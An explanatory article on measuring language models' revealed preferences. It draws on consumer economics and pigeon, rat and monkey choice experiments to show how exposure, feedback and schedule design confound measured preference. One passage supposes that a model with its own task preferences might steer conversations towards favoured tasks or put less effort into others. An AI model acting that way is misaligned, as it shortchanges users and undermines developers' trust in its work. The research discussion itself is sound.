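# Measuring the Revealed Preferences of Language Models When Exposure and Training Confound Choice

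## What is a revealed preference, and why is consumption a poor measure of it?

A revealed preference is a disposition to choose one option over another that an observer infers from a subject's choices rather than from what the subject says it likes. Economists introduced the idea to study consumers. Animal researchers use a similar idea because animals cannot say what they like, and in the last few years others have begun to apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models do not choose at random between two tasks, but it is hard to tell whether the pattern is a preference or only reflects what the model has already encountered, in training or earlier in the same conversation. Researchers who study animals and consumers have long faced the same kind of problem.

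Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that economists define preference by choice and drop all reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), most economists never went that far, and Samuelson may later have changed his mind. But economists still infer preferences from choices. Suppose a shopper with £10 buys a basket of apples for £9 and leaves a basket of pears that costs £8. The shopper could have bought the pears, and so ranks the apples higher. Laffont (2018) states the general rule in *Revelation of Preferences*, which is that a rational consumer must value any cheaper bundle less than the bundle he chose. If the pears had cost £12, the purchase would not show which basket the shopper preferred. The inference therefore requires knowing both what the subject chose and what else it could have chosen. Many such choices from different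 menus yield a ranking, provided they do not contradict one another.

A stated preference is what a subject says it prefers when the answer has no consequences. In people, statements and choices carry different information. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI system predicted people's choices under risk from either their earlier choices or what they had said about their preferences. Predictions from earlier choices were more accurate on average, and as few as two choices could be as predictive as the statements.

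Stated and revealed preferences are harder to tell apart in a language model, because its statements and its choices are both text. An answer counts as a choice if the model then faces its consequences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, count the picks of twenty models as revealed preferences because each model had to begin the task it had just picked. They reject an earlier study that labelled models' answers to an imaginary trolley problem "revealed", since those answers had no consequences for the models.

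### Why the amount consumed misleads

Consumption is how much of an option the subject actually receives or does, such as food eaten, drug taken or tasks completed. It is often easier to record than choice, and people tend to eat more of what they like, though not always. The survey *Orosensory fat taste sensitivity and dietary patterns in young Lebanese adults* found that liking correlated positively with habitual intake for some foods, including mixed nuts, steaks and chocolate spreads, but not for others. For white cheese the correlation was negative, though not statistically significant after correction. White cheese is a staple in Lebanon and is often eaten as part of another dish, so household habit and availability may determine how much of it a person eats.

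Suppose a canteen serves soup every day and curry only on Fridays. In one month, an office worker eats twenty lunches there, having soup on sixteen days and curry on the four Fridays. She chose curry every time both were available. Measured by consumption, though, she prefers soup four to one, because soup was the only option on the other sixteen days.

Her choices on those Fridays are also confounded, because by then she has eaten soup four days running and may be tired of it. Psychologists call this sensory-specific satiety, and it can be large. *Sensory specific satiety* describes an experiment in which the pleasantness of a food fell by 24.7 millimetres on the rating scale over a meal of it, while the average for foods the participants had not eaten fell by 3.8. If the canteen had served curry from Monday to Thursday, she might have chosen soup on Friday. Her earlier meals would then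 have influenced the choice itself, so counting choices instead of portions would not have removed the problem.

Her experience of the options matters too. If the canteen adds dumplings to the Friday menu and she stays with curry, she may dislike dumplings, or she may never have tried them. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2012) studied American shoppers who had moved between regions, comparing people who now faced the same shops but had lived in different places. They found that brand preferences formed over people's lives were highly persistent and explained 40 percent of the geographic variation in market shares. An earlier version of the paper reported significant effects from experiences fifty years in the past.

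Whether the shoppers' past exposure is a confound, meaning a factor that varies along with the one under study and could produce the same result, depends on the question. Exposure created their preference for the old brand rather than just hiding what they preferred, and they kept that preference in shops where the brand had no advantage in price or supply. A forecast of next month's sales should therefore count the preference as real. But exposure is a confound if the goal is to learn which brand people would choose if they knew the brands equally well.

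Feedback is the most serious problem, because it can produce a strong pattern of consumption without any preference. Suppose the office worker is indifferent and takes a tray at random each day. The cook starts with one tray of soup and one of curry, and after each lunch replaces the tray she took and adds another of the same kind. An early run of soup therefore makes soup more likely later. Mathematicians call this arrangement Pólya's urn. After a month of twenty lunches, every split from all soup to all curry is equally likely, so the chance of sixteen or more lunches of one kind is 10 in 21. If the cook had kept the trays equal whatever she took, the chance would be about 1 in 85. Animal researchers get the equivalent of equal trays from dependent schedules, which fix the ratio of rewards whatever the subject does.

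The loop can also run through the subject's body. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* reports that most rats chose sweet water over intravenous cocaine when offered both, yet rats worked harder for cocaine when the experimenters kept increasing the effort required for a reward until the animal gave up. The explanation was that cocaine is a stimulant, so each dose made the animal more active, and the extra activity looked like a higher valuation of the drug. When the experimenters forced gaps between doses so that less of the drug built up, the effort rats would make for cocaine fell considerably. Gaps between servings of sweet water had no such effect. Beckmann, Chow and Hutsell (2019), in *Cocaine-associated decision-making*, discuss a stronger hypothesis, that the preference for cocaine is itself a by-product of intake because the drug already in the animal makes the alternatives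 less attractive. To test this, an experimenter has to keep intake and preference from changing together.

### What a language model is

A language model takes in text and computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, its developer adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. In post-training, the developer turns this predictor into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and using reinforcement learning to make highly rated outputs more frequent. The internal numbers normally stay fixed after release.

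The prompt is the text that a user or developer supplies. The context window is all the text the model can use when it answers, including its own earlier replies. It is the model's only record of the current session. Nothing from one conversation carries over to the next unless other software saves notes and pastes them back in.

To write, the model turns its scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. If it must answer "A" or "B", and those two tokens have scores a and b, then, leaving all other tokens aside,

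P(A) = exp(a/T) / (exp(a/T) + exp(b/T)),

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters. With a one point above b, the model picks A 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 88 percent at 0.5 and 62 percent at 2. Nothing about the model has changed between those three figures, so a choice percentage means little without the temperature behind it. Wang and colleagues ran all their models at 1.

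Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this formula is exactly the conditional logit, a standard model of consumer choice from the 1970s. This lets them treat the scores as a utility index and estimate, for instance, how averse a model is to risk. But the scores attach to the labels "A" and "B", not directly to the goods behind them, so a bias towards the letter A, or towards whichever option comes first, also enters the supposed utility. Buchanan and Foster found a clear gap between the models' coherence about economic content and their ability to ignore economically irrelevant features.

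A model's choices also depend on the persona it is writing as. Post-training makes a helpful assistant the default, but a few lines in the prompt can switch the model to another persona. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had Google's Gemma-3-27B choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks, and computed a score for each task from its choices. They did this with the default assistant and again with a prompt that set up an "evil" persona. The two sets of scores correlated at −0.146, so the assistant's preferences were almost no help in predicting the evil persona's choices. A measured preference therefore describes a model under a particular prompt, and whether it holds under other prompts has to be tested.

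### Two senses of exposure

Exposure means a subject's past contact with an option. For a language model, it has two senses that are easy to confuse. Exposure within a session is whatever is in the context window when the model chooses, including descriptions of the options, worked examples and tasks the model has already done. Exposure in training covers the pretraining text and the behaviour that post-training rewarded.

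An experiment by Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, illustrates the first sense. They built a virtual environment of four rooms, each with twenty letters on one theme. One room held coding problems, and another held criticism and belittling remarks. Before a model could choose where to go, the software took it through all four rooms and showed it the first 25 words of every letter. The model wrote a short impression of each room, and those impressions stayed in its context for the whole session. The tour made the model equally familiar with every room at the start. Afterwards, however, the software kept feeding back a log of up to a hundred of the model's latest actions, so a model that had spent a long time in the coding room chose its next move with a log full of coding problems in its context. Its earlier choices could therefore influence its later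 ones, much as the cook's trays did, even though a model does not get full.

An experimenter can't return a rat to its condition before the first dose, but can start a model in a fresh session that retains nothing from earlier ones. The experimenter can also write the history that the new session begins with, so that each option gets the same number of turns.

Training exposure happens before the experiment begins, and outsiders rarely know how much of each topic a model has read or which answers earned reward. Reinforcement learning may also create a feedback loop, since it can only strengthen outputs that the model already produces occasionally, and outputs the model favors early have more chances to be strengthened. Comparing a finished model with its base model, the version before post-training, would help to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. Wang and colleagues had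 no access to base models and say that they cannot test which of the preferences they found come from pretraining. Even with a complete record of the training, the shoppers' problem would remain. A model that picks coding tasks because post-training rewarded coding still has a disposition to pick them, even though it came from training.

### What the word implies, and who wants the measurement

"Preference" here means a behavioural disposition and implies nothing about feeling. Philosophers disagree about whether a preference is anything more than that. On the mentalist view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, preferences are states of mind, and a machine without a mind can only behave as if it had them. Functionalists identify a preference by its role in producing behaviour, whether in a person, an animal or a machine. Researchers can measure preferences in the behavioural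 sense without settling this dispute. Wang and colleagues explicitly use this sense and take no position on whether models have experiences or moral status.

One reason to measure a model's preferences is to predict its behaviour. A model that prefers some tasks may steer conversations towards them or put less work into others. Models also make decisions for people. Buchanan and Foster argue that when a user delegates an investment decision, the model's attitude to risk affects the choice, and their estimates of that attitude differ by nearly a factor of four between model families. Researchers in alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, worry about preferences that conflict with a user's. They also worry about unstable preferences, because someone could exploit a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A by offering it a series of trades that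 each look acceptable but together leave it worse off.

The remaining reason is the possible welfare of the systems themselves. *Some promising research directions in AI welfare*, an essay from the research group Eleos, separates the question of whether a system can fare well or badly from that of what would be good for it if it could. Preference measurements are relevant mainly to the second question. Tagliabue and Dung assume that if a system has welfare, it is better off, other things equal, when more of its preferences are satisfied. Few philosophers think that satisfying just any preference makes a life go better, and most who defend the general idea would first exclude misinformed preferences.

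These purposes require different things from a measurement. A company forecasting its model's behavior does not need to know where a disposition came from, as long as its customers' prompts resemble those in the test. A welfare researcher has to rule out more explanations. If a model picks poetry over spreadsheets only because poetry was listed first, or because the last five tasks in its context were poems, then giving it more poetry would not benefit it, even assuming that something could.

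## How can an experimenter fix the rewards a subject receives?

The office worker kept getting soup because the cook restocked whatever she took. A laboratory animal can get into a similar loop, because its behaviour in the standard test of choice alters its rewards. In this test, a hungry pigeon faces a disc, called a key, that lights up red or green. Pecking this key sometimes produces grain, and pecking a second key changes the first key's colour. The grain is a reinforcer, a reward that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent. The rule that determines when a peck produces grain is called a schedule. The experimenter gives each colour its own schedule and records how the pigeon divides its pecks and time between the colours.

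On an interval schedule, a timer runs for a varying period and then makes one reward available. The next peck in that colour collects the reward and restarts the timer. Suppose red and green have separate timers that each average two minutes. A pigeon that switches every few seconds collects about 30 rewards an hour in each colour. Another pigeon stays in red and visits green briefly at random moments, on average once every ten minutes. It also collects about 30 rewards an hour in red, but only about five in green, where the average gap between rewards is two minutes for the timer plus ten until the pigeon's next visit. The schedules are identical, yet this pigeon gets six times as many rewards in red, so the experimenter can't tell whether it stays there because it likes red or because red has given it more rewards.

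Prelec and Herrnstein (1978), in *Feedback functions for reinforcement*, use the term feedback function for a rule that gives the rewards received as a function of behaviour. For randomly timed pecks on an interval schedule the rule is

R = 1 / (1/r + 1/B),

where r is the highest rate of reward the timer allows, B is the rate of pecking and R is the rate of reward the subject receives. Prelec and Herrnstein point out that an equation relating behaviour to rewards received has no true independent variable, because the subject helps to determine both sides.

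Their experiment shows how much this can distort a measure of preference. Four pigeons had three keys. The centre and right keys had identical interval schedules, and the left key had a ratio schedule, which gives a reward after a certain average number of pecks, however long they take. With all three keys available, the pigeons pecked left and right about equally. When the experimenters covered the centre key, pecking rose by 40 pecks a minute on the left and only 7 on the right, so the pigeons now pecked left about 1.7 times as often as right. Although the schedules on those two keys hadn't changed, every pigeon reversed its preference between them at least once. Extra pecks on a ratio schedule earn proportionally more grain, while on an interval schedule the timer limits what they can earn, so most of the pecks that had gone to the centre key went left.

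The feedback is even stronger when both options use ratio schedules. If one peck in 30 produces grain on average in either colour, a pigeon that makes 90 percent of its pecks in red gets about 90 percent of its grain there, and a pigeon that makes 10 percent gets about 10. Any split of pecks would match the split of rewards, so a match is not evidence of anything. If one colour requires fewer pecks, the pigeon gets the most grain by never leaving it. *Choice Dynamics in Concurrent Ratio Schedules of Reinforcement* (Bell-Garrison, 2018) describes a 1975 experiment by Herrnstein and Loveland in which pigeons did nearly that, even when the two requirements were close. When a subject settles on one option, the experimenter gets a ratio with a zero in it, and the subject stops learning what the other option offers.

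### One timer for both options

Stubbs and Pliskoff published a remedy in *Concurrent Responding with Fixed Relative Rate of Reinforcement* (1969). They used a single timer for both colours. Each time it ran out, the equipment assigned the next reward to red or green, in an irregular order but in proportions the experimenters had set beforehand. The timer then stopped until the pigeon collected that reward by pecking in the assigned colour. If the reward was assigned to green, pecking in red produced no reward. Researchers call this a dependent schedule.

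Suppose the pigeon that visits green once every ten minutes now has one timer, averaging one minute, that assigns half the rewards to each colour. The pigeon collects a red reward at once, but a green reward stops the timer until the pigeon next visits green. The average gap between rewards is therefore one minute plus half of ten minutes, or six minutes, and the pigeon gets about five rewards of each colour in an hour.

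| Rewards per hour (red, green) | Two separate timers | One shared timer |
|---|---|---|
| Pigeon that switches every few seconds | about 30, 30 | about 30, 30 |
| Pigeon that visits green every ten minutes | about 30, 5 | about 5, 5 |

The pigeon can slow the supply of rewards but can't change their ratio, except for the one reward that may be uncollected when the session ends.

Stubbs and Pliskoff found that the shares of pecks and time in each colour came close to the share of rewards they had assigned to it. The rate of pecking while a colour was showing changed little, so the pigeons mainly responded by staying longer in the colour with more rewards. They also switched less often as the split of rewards moved away from half and half.

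The experimenters then discouraged switching in two ways. The first was a changeover delay, a period after each switch during which no peck can produce food. Experimenters add such delays because food that arrives just after a switch can teach the pigeon to alternate. With 75 percent of rewards in one colour and 25 percent in the other, they lengthened the delay from 2 seconds to 32. The pigeons switched less often, but the richer colour's share of pecks and time stayed constant. In the second, the pigeon had to make 20 responses to change the colour. The richer colour's share then rose above 90 percent, although that colour still supplied only 75 percent of the food.

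A 90 percent share is nine pecks to one, so the pigeons' allocation had changed a lot while the reward ratio stayed at three to one. A dependent schedule therefore does not determine what the subject does, which is essential if a preference is to show up. But the 20-response requirement for switching colours had nothing to do with liking red or green. A pigeon reluctant to make those responses may have kept pecking in the richer colour while a reward waited in the other, and those wasted pecks would also count as choices.

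### Reading a preference from the bias

To find a preference in these numbers, the experimenter has to subtract the part that the rewards explain. The usual tool is the generalised matching equation,

log(B1/B2) = a log(R1/R2) + log b.

B1 and B2 are the responses to the two options, or the time spent on them, and R1 and R2 are the rewards received from each. The sensitivity, a, measures how strongly behaviour follows the reward ratio. The bias, b, is any lean towards one option that the reward ratio doesn't explain. When a and b both equal 1, the share of responses equals the share of rewards, which is called strict matching. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* reports that a is usually about 0.8 in non-human animals, so their responses tend to be split a little more evenly than their rewards.

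Without logarithms, the equation is B1/B2 = b × (R1/R2)^a. Suppose option 1 delivers rewards three times as often as option 2, the subject responds to it 4.8 times as often, and a is 0.8. The rewards alone would produce a response ratio of 3^0.8, or about 2.4. The observed ratio is about twice that, so b is about 2.

This calculation took a as known. If the experimenter had assumed strict matching, the same pecks would have given a bias of 1.6, and the experimenter can't tell from a single reward ratio which figure is right. If the rewards were reversed, so that option 2 was rewarded three times as often, the same subject would have a response ratio of 2 divided by 2.4, or about 0.83. Multiplying the two response ratios, 4.8 and 0.83, gives b squared, so the experimenter can find b without knowing a. The simplest design sets the rewards equal. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the reward term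 disappears and the response ratio equals the bias, whatever the sensitivity.

The 20-response requirement for switching applied in both directions, so it presumably favoured whichever colour gave more food, and would have favoured the other colour if the experimenters had reversed the split. In the equation, that is a change in sensitivity, a. With an a of 2 and no bias, a reward ratio of three produces a response ratio of nine. An experimenter who assumed the usual a of 0.8 would calculate a bias of about 3.7 and report a strong preference for a colour that merely gave more food. Experimenters also can't safely guess whether a switching requirement will raise or lower sensitivity. Longer changeover delays usually raise it on independent interval schedules, but Bell-Garrison found that they generally lowered it in three pigeons on ratio schedules.

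Even a correctly estimated bias is only a remainder. If red produces corn and green produces wheat, a lean towards red may be a preference for corn, but the pigeon may also like the colour. The experimenter can swap the foods to find out. Suppose the pigeon makes three pecks for corn to every one for wheat when corn is on red, and four to every three when corn is on green. If the two influences multiply, the preference for corn is a factor of 2 and the preference for red a factor of 1.5, since 2 × 1.5 is 3 and 2 ÷ 1.5 is four thirds. (The same swap can separate a language model's preference for a task from its position bias.)

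Davison and Baum (2007), in *Local Effects of Delayed Food*, provide evidence that the bias does respond to differences between the rewards themselves. They ran five pigeons on a single timer that allocated each food delivery to the left or the right key, in ratios that ranged within a session from 27:1 to 1:27. In some conditions the food arrived several seconds after the peck that earned it. When the delays differed, the bias usually favoured the key with the shorter one, and when they were equal it was close to zero. The pigeons' responsiveness to the reward ratio did not change systematically, so the experiment could separate the frequency of the rewards on each key from their quality.

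However, their data did not fit the matching equation exactly. On a logarithmic plot the points followed a curve, and the equation requires a straight line. Davison and Baum used another model,

B1/B2 = c × (d R1 + R2) / (d R2 + R1),

where c is the bias and d measures how well the subject can tell which option produced the food. If d is 1, the subject can't tell at all and the reward ratio has no effect. As d grows, the model approaches strict matching with a bias. When R1 and R2 are equal the fraction is 1, whatever d may be, and the response ratio again equals the bias. An experiment with equal rewards therefore gives the same answer under both equations, while one with a 3:1 split depends on choosing the right one.

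Equal totals don't remove the influence of recent rewards. In earlier experiments, Davison and Baum found that pigeons strongly favoured the key that had just produced food for about 20 to 25 seconds, and that several deliveries in a row from one key increased this preference. A random order of assignment contains such runs even when the totals are equal. *Nonstable Concurrent Choice in Pigeons* reports that behaviour in a session depended mostly on that session's reward ratio but partly on rewards from previous days' sessions. The same experiment found no evidence that pigeons performed differently under independent and non-independent scheduling. This is reassuring for anyone comparing results across the two, and suggests that the reason to tie the schedules together is to control what the subject receives.

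### When rewards depend on work

Many rewards depend on work rather than waiting. Shull and Pliskoff developed non-independent ratio schedules for these in 1971. A response to either option counts towards the requirements of both. When the subject completes the requirement for the option it is not using, that reward is held until it switches. A neglected option therefore becomes more likely to give a reward, as it does on an interval schedule, and subjects are less inclined to respond to only one option.

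Meisch and Gomez (2016), in *Concurrent nonindependent fixed‐ratio schedules of alcohol self‐administration*, used this arrangement with five rhesus monkeys. Each monkey could drink from two spouts, one with 16 percent alcohol and the other with 8 percent, and earned each small drink by touching the spouts with its mouth. The number of contacts required was always the same for both liquids. It started at one and doubled until the monkey's responding began to decline, reaching 256 for two of the animals. The experimenters used identical lights at both spouts and swapped the liquids between spouts every session, so that a preference for one side would not look like a preference for one drink.

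At one contact per drink, all five monkeys preferred the 8 percent solution to the 16 percent one. As the requirement grew, all of them shifted towards the stronger solution. Two came to prefer it clearly and two slightly, while the monkey with the least experience of drinking alcohol shifted least. When the experimenters reduced the requirement again, the preference for 8 percent returned. Which drink the monkeys preferred therefore depended on how many contacts a drink required. One plausible reason is that a 16 percent drink delivers twice as much alcohol for the same work, which matters more when the work is hard.

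But the monkeys decided how many drinks of each kind to take, and the numbers changed as the requirement rose. The effect of the requirement is therefore mixed with the effect of how much alcohol and liquid they had already drunk. The schedule also favours alternation. At a requirement of 32, a monkey that makes 32 contacts at the left spout gets a drink there, and its next contact at the right spout produces a second one. It gets two drinks for 33 contacts, while staying on the left would have taken 64. Some of its visits to the right may have more to do with needing fewer contacts than with the drink offered there.

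A non-independent ratio schedule on its own lets the subject's choices determine the reward ratio. Bell-Garrison ran pigeons on such schedules, and in many sessions a bird stayed with one colour throughout. A further experiment added Stubbs and Pliskoff's rule, so that only one colour could deliver a reward at a time and the computer chose which. For one pigeon, Bell-Garrison kept the work requirements equal and varied the split of its 60 rewards per session, from 30 in each colour to 51 in one and 9 in the other. Its pecks followed the rewards with a sensitivity of 0.92. Two other pigeons always received 30 rewards in each colour while the requirements varied, the most unequal being an average of 10 pecks in one colour and 50 in the other. Their pecks barely followed the requirements, with slopes of 0.13 and 0.07, which means that a fivefold difference in the requirement shifts the response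 ratio by about 23 percent in one bird and 12 percent in the other.

The experiment used only three pigeons, and each had only one of the two treatments. But the contrast is large, and it supports the view that the birds' choices had depended more on the rewards they received than on the nominal terms of each schedule. The result does not show that pigeons are indifferent to effort, because pecks in either colour counted towards both requirements, and a bird could do most of the work for a green reward while it was in red. To test whether the birds would avoid a harder task, an experimenter would have to require the work for each option to be done in that option.

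### What a fixed ratio leaves uncontrolled

A subject may earn a reward at one option and obtain it at the other. It earns the reward by meeting the condition that makes it available, and obtains it by making the response that delivers it. MacDonall (2005), in *Earning And Obtaining Reinforcers Under Concurrent Interval Scheduling*, argues that researchers had overlooked this difference. Two ordinary interval timers both run while a rat is at the left lever, so the rat earns rewards at both levers and obtains the right-hand ones after it switches. An hour at either lever therefore earns the same amount. MacDonall wanted to know what happens when an hour at one lever earns more than an hour at the other.

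MacDonall built the choice from two kinds of schedule, which *Synthesizing concurrent interval performances* (MacDonall, 2000) had called stay and switch schedules. At each lever, the stay schedule arranges rewards for staying there and the switch schedule arranges rewards for switching away. An experimenter can set these separately, so that a rat earns more rewards per unit of time spent at one lever than at the other. The generalised matching equation described the rats' behaviour only when the two earning rates were equal. An equation that included both the earning rates and the rates of obtaining rewards described the results in every condition.

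Suppose a rat obtains 30 rewards at each lever, but both timers run only while it is at the left one. All its food is then earned by time spent on the left, so the rat has good reason to stay there and make short trips to the right to collect. An experimenter who looked only at the equal rewards would call this a bias towards the left lever, even if the rat did not care which lever it pressed. *The stay/switch model of concurrent choice* (MacDonall, 2009) found that changing the ratio of rewards obtained was neither necessary nor sufficient to change rats' preferences, as measured by their response ratios. *The stay/switch model describes choice among magnitudes of reinforcers* (MacDonall, 2008) had reached a similar conclusion when the size of the rewards varied.

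These results are a serious objection to the idea that fixing the rewards obtained fixes everything about reward that matters. The objection is weaker against Stubbs and Pliskoff's own procedure, because its single timer runs whichever colour the pigeon is in, and time in either colour earns rewards at nearly the same rate. The rates differ slightly because the timer stops whenever a reward is waiting in the other colour. With a 75:25 split, a long stay in the leaner colour is more likely to run into such a stop than an equally long stay in the richer colour. With a 50:50 split the risks are equal, which is another reason to prefer equal rewards when measuring bias.

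The method also fixes only the ratio of rewards, not their rate. Under the shared timer, the pigeon that seldom visited green received ten rewards an hour, while the one that switched constantly received about 60. By the end of the hour, the two differed in hunger and in how much experience they had with both foods. Ending the session after a set number of rewards, as Bell-Garrison did, equalises the totals, but the pigeon that seldom visited green then needs about six times as long to finish.

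A pigeon that is reluctant to peck green also loses food, and animals learn from such losses. With two separate timers, it would lose only the green rewards it failed to collect. With one timer, it loses red rewards as well, because no more arrive in red until it has taken the reward in green. A pigeon that strongly prefers red therefore has an incentive to check green more often, partly to make more red rewards available, so the measured bias may understate its preference. The pecks that the experimenter counts as choices also deliver the food, so choosing is still not separated from consuming, a problem that the concurrent-chains procedure addresses.

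## How can choosing be separated from consuming?

If each choice also delivers a drug, the drug's effects can hide which dose the animal prefers. Rhesus monkeys almost always choose a large dose of cocaine over a small one. But when experimenters vary the size of each injection, animals press most for intermediate doses and less for large ones, as Banks and Negus (2012) describe in *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration*. A large dose can slow an animal down, for instance by impairing its movement, without being any less attractive. Offering two levers at once helps, because a sluggish animal presses both more slowly and the split between them need not change. But the animal still receives a dose with each choice, and may make its next choice under the influence. Other designs don't deliver the reward while the animal is choosing.

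### A separate stage for the reward

In the concurrent-chains procedure, a pigeon faces two lit keys, each with its own timer, and the timers have the same average interval. The first peck on a key after its timer runs out changes that key's colour and darkens the other key, but delivers no food. This begins a second stage, in which the pigeon waits or works for food on that option's terms. After the food, both keys light up again. The experimenter measures preference only by how the pigeon divided its pecks between the keys in the first stage.

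Equal timers make both second stages equally easy to reach, so easier access can't explain why a pigeon pecks one key more than the other. Separating the stages also lets us compare options that require different behaviour. If one option requires fifty quick pecks for grain and the other only a wait, a count of all pecks will favour the fifty-peck option even when the pigeon dislikes it. First-stage pecks avoid this bias because both keys have the same requirement at that stage.

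The second stage can also be an activity. In *Effects of Antecedent and Consequence Secondary Targets on Intraverbal Teaching*, Cifuentes, Goyal and Shawler (2026) offered a four-year-old boy with autism a yellow card and a blue one. His pick decided whether the teacher mentioned a fact about a pictured object before asking him to name it or after he named it. Over 30 trials he chose one format 63.3 percent of the time, but his preference switched between blocks of ten trials. Thirty flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in five, so this is weak evidence of any preference.

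### How the first stage changes the answer

Fantino (1969), in *Choice and rate of reinforcement*, tested whether first-stage pecks depend only on what the second stages offer. Food came three times as often in one second stage as in the other, and Fantino tried three different pairs of equal first-stage timers. The pigeons' split changed with the timers. Fantino's explanation, the delay-reduction hypothesis, is that a second stage attracts a subject according to how much closer to food the subject is on entering it. The predicted share of first-stage pecks for option 1 is

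(T − t1) / [(T − t1) + (T − t2)],

where t1 and t2 are the average waits for food in the two second stages, and T is the average wait from the start of the first stage.

If two first-stage timers average 60 seconds each and run together, a pigeon that keeps checking both keys can enter the second stage about every 30 seconds. With second-stage delays of 10 and 30 seconds, which average 20, T is 50 seconds. Entering the 10-second option brings the pigeon 40 seconds closer to food, and entering the 30-second option brings it 20 seconds closer, so the predicted share for the 10-second option is 40/60, or 0.67. If the timers average 240 seconds instead, T is 140 seconds, the reductions are 130 and 110 seconds, and the predicted share falls to 0.54.

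| Average of each first-stage timer | T | Predicted share for the 10-second option |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 30 | 1.00 |
| 40 seconds | 40 | 0.75 |
| 60 seconds | 50 | 0.67 |
| 240 seconds | 140 | 0.54 |

The food and its delays are the same in every row. An experimenter using 20-second timers would report an absolute preference, and one using 240-second timers would report something close to indifference. One using 40-second timers would find three pecks to one, exactly the ratio of the two reward rates, and might conclude that pigeons simply match their pecks to the food. The differences are easier to understand as proportions of the whole wait, since 20 seconds is a much larger part of a 50-second wait than of a 140-second one.

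The formula predicts pigeons' choices well when the first-stage timers are equal. Fantino and Davison (1983), in *Choice*, ran six pigeons through 56 conditions and found an average deviation from its predictions of 0.04 with equal timers and 0.18 with unequal ones. The evidence from people is mixed. *Undermatching in humans to amount of reinforcement* (1985) reports that people's choices tended to follow the size of the reward less closely as the first stage grew longer, as the hypothesis predicts. Belke, Pierce and Powell (1989), in *Determinants of choice for pigeons and humans on concurrent-chains schedules of reinforcement*, gave four students tokens exchangeable for money and found that delay-reduction equations did not predict their choices when the first-stage timers were unequal.

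When the options differ only in delay, the length of the first stage affects how strongly animals prefer the shorter delay, but doesn't reverse the preference. In *Temporal context effects on suboptimal choice*, McDevitt, Pisklak and colleagues (2024) found a case where it does. One option gave pigeons food on 20 percent of trials, and the colour of the key in the second stage showed whether food was coming. The other gave food on 50 percent of trials, but its colours were uninformative. When a single peck was enough to enter the second stage, the birds chose the 20 percent option 92 percent of the time. When entry took 30 seconds on average, they chose it 20 percent of the time. In a second experiment with different timings, birds chose it 96 percent of the time after a short first stage and 6 percent after a long one.

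McDevitt and colleagues had predicted the reversal from a model that extends delay reduction. In the model, a colour that reliably precedes food becomes a reward itself, and it affects choice most when the first stage is short. Showing that a subject prefers one option therefore requires results from several first-stage lengths, at least when the rewards are uncertain. The measured preference also depended on which pecks were counted. Among the birds that finished the first experiment on the 30-second timer, the 20 percent option received 20 percent of all first-stage pecks but 43 percent of the first pecks.

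### Equal experience before the choice

A pigeon that rarely pecks one key rarely enters that key's second stage, so it learns less about that option. One remedy is forced sampling, in which the experimenter includes some trials with only one option and presents each option alone equally often. Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, gave rats 12 trials a day. On the first four, the rats had access to one lever at a time, alternating between one that delivered intravenous cocaine and one that delivered water sweetened with saccharin. On the other eight, they chose between the two levers. They were indifferent on the first day and preferred saccharin from the second, and 94 percent ended up preferring it.

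The sampling trials suggest that these rats had learned what the cocaine lever did. From day 7 they took nearly all the cocaine samples available, and they were much slower to press that lever (about 49 seconds, compared with 6 for saccharin), so they could evidently tell the two apart. The cocaine also had some value to them. When only the cocaine lever produced a reward, another group of rats came to prefer it, though not until day 11.

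The trials were ten minutes apart. *Probing the decision-making mechanisms underlying choice between drug and nondrug rewards*, which used the same spacing, explains that the gap is meant to keep rats from choosing under the influence of the previous dose. Lenoir and colleagues tested that influence directly by giving ten rats free access to cocaine for an hour just before their choices. These rats still developed a strong preference for saccharin. This counts against the hypothesis that cocaine in the body makes the alternatives less attractive, at least for alternatives as attractive as saccharin.

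Sampling equalises experience only until free choice begins. Rats chose cocaine on about 16 percent of free trials, so on a typical day they had about three doses of cocaine and nearly nine drinks of saccharin. The proportion of forced trials limits how unequal experience can become. With four forced trials and eight free ones, a rat that always picks the same lever gets that reward ten times and the other twice. McDevitt and colleagues forced two trials in every three, one for each option, so a pigeon that always made the same choice got that option only twice as often as the other.

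### Reward first, choice later

Conditioned place preference goes further by leaving the dose entirely to the experimenter. McKendrick and Graziane (2020) describe the procedure in *Drug-Induced Conditioned Place Preference and Its Practical Use in Substance Use Disorder*. An animal first explores an apparatus whose compartments differ in wall pattern and floor texture, while the experimenter records where it spends its time. During conditioning, the experimenter confines the animal to one compartment after injecting a drug and, at another time, to the other compartment after injecting an inactive fluid. On the test day, the animal gets no drug and can move freely. If it spends more time in the drug compartment than it did at the start, the experimenter infers that the drug was rewarding.

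Every animal has had the same doses in the same places, whatever it would have chosen. But the test measures attraction to a place, which can have causes other than a rewarding drug, and equal exposure can itself create the preference being measured. McKendrick and Graziane found that five days of morphine injections made animals anxious as well as giving them a preference for the morphine compartment. When they removed the anxiety with ketamine, the preference did not appear. The animals may have been drawn to the compartment because morphine had relieved anxiety there that earlier injections had caused.

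Cocaine produces a preference for a compartment when the animal enters it up to five minutes after the injection, but an aversion when it enters 15 minutes after. Poor memory and restlessness can also hide a preference. An animal that learned about a compartment while drugged may remember it poorly when sober. Cocaine makes animals restless, and one that becomes restless again in the cocaine compartment may leave it more often.

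Some experimenters pair the drug with the compartment the animal liked less at the start. But an animal that avoided a compartment partly by chance will tend to spend more time there at the next test even if the drug did nothing. A control group that receives only inactive injections shows how large this drift is. A more basic limit, which *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* lists, is that the animal never acts to get the drug, so the test can't show whether it would work for the drug or give up food for it.

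### Many choices, one reward

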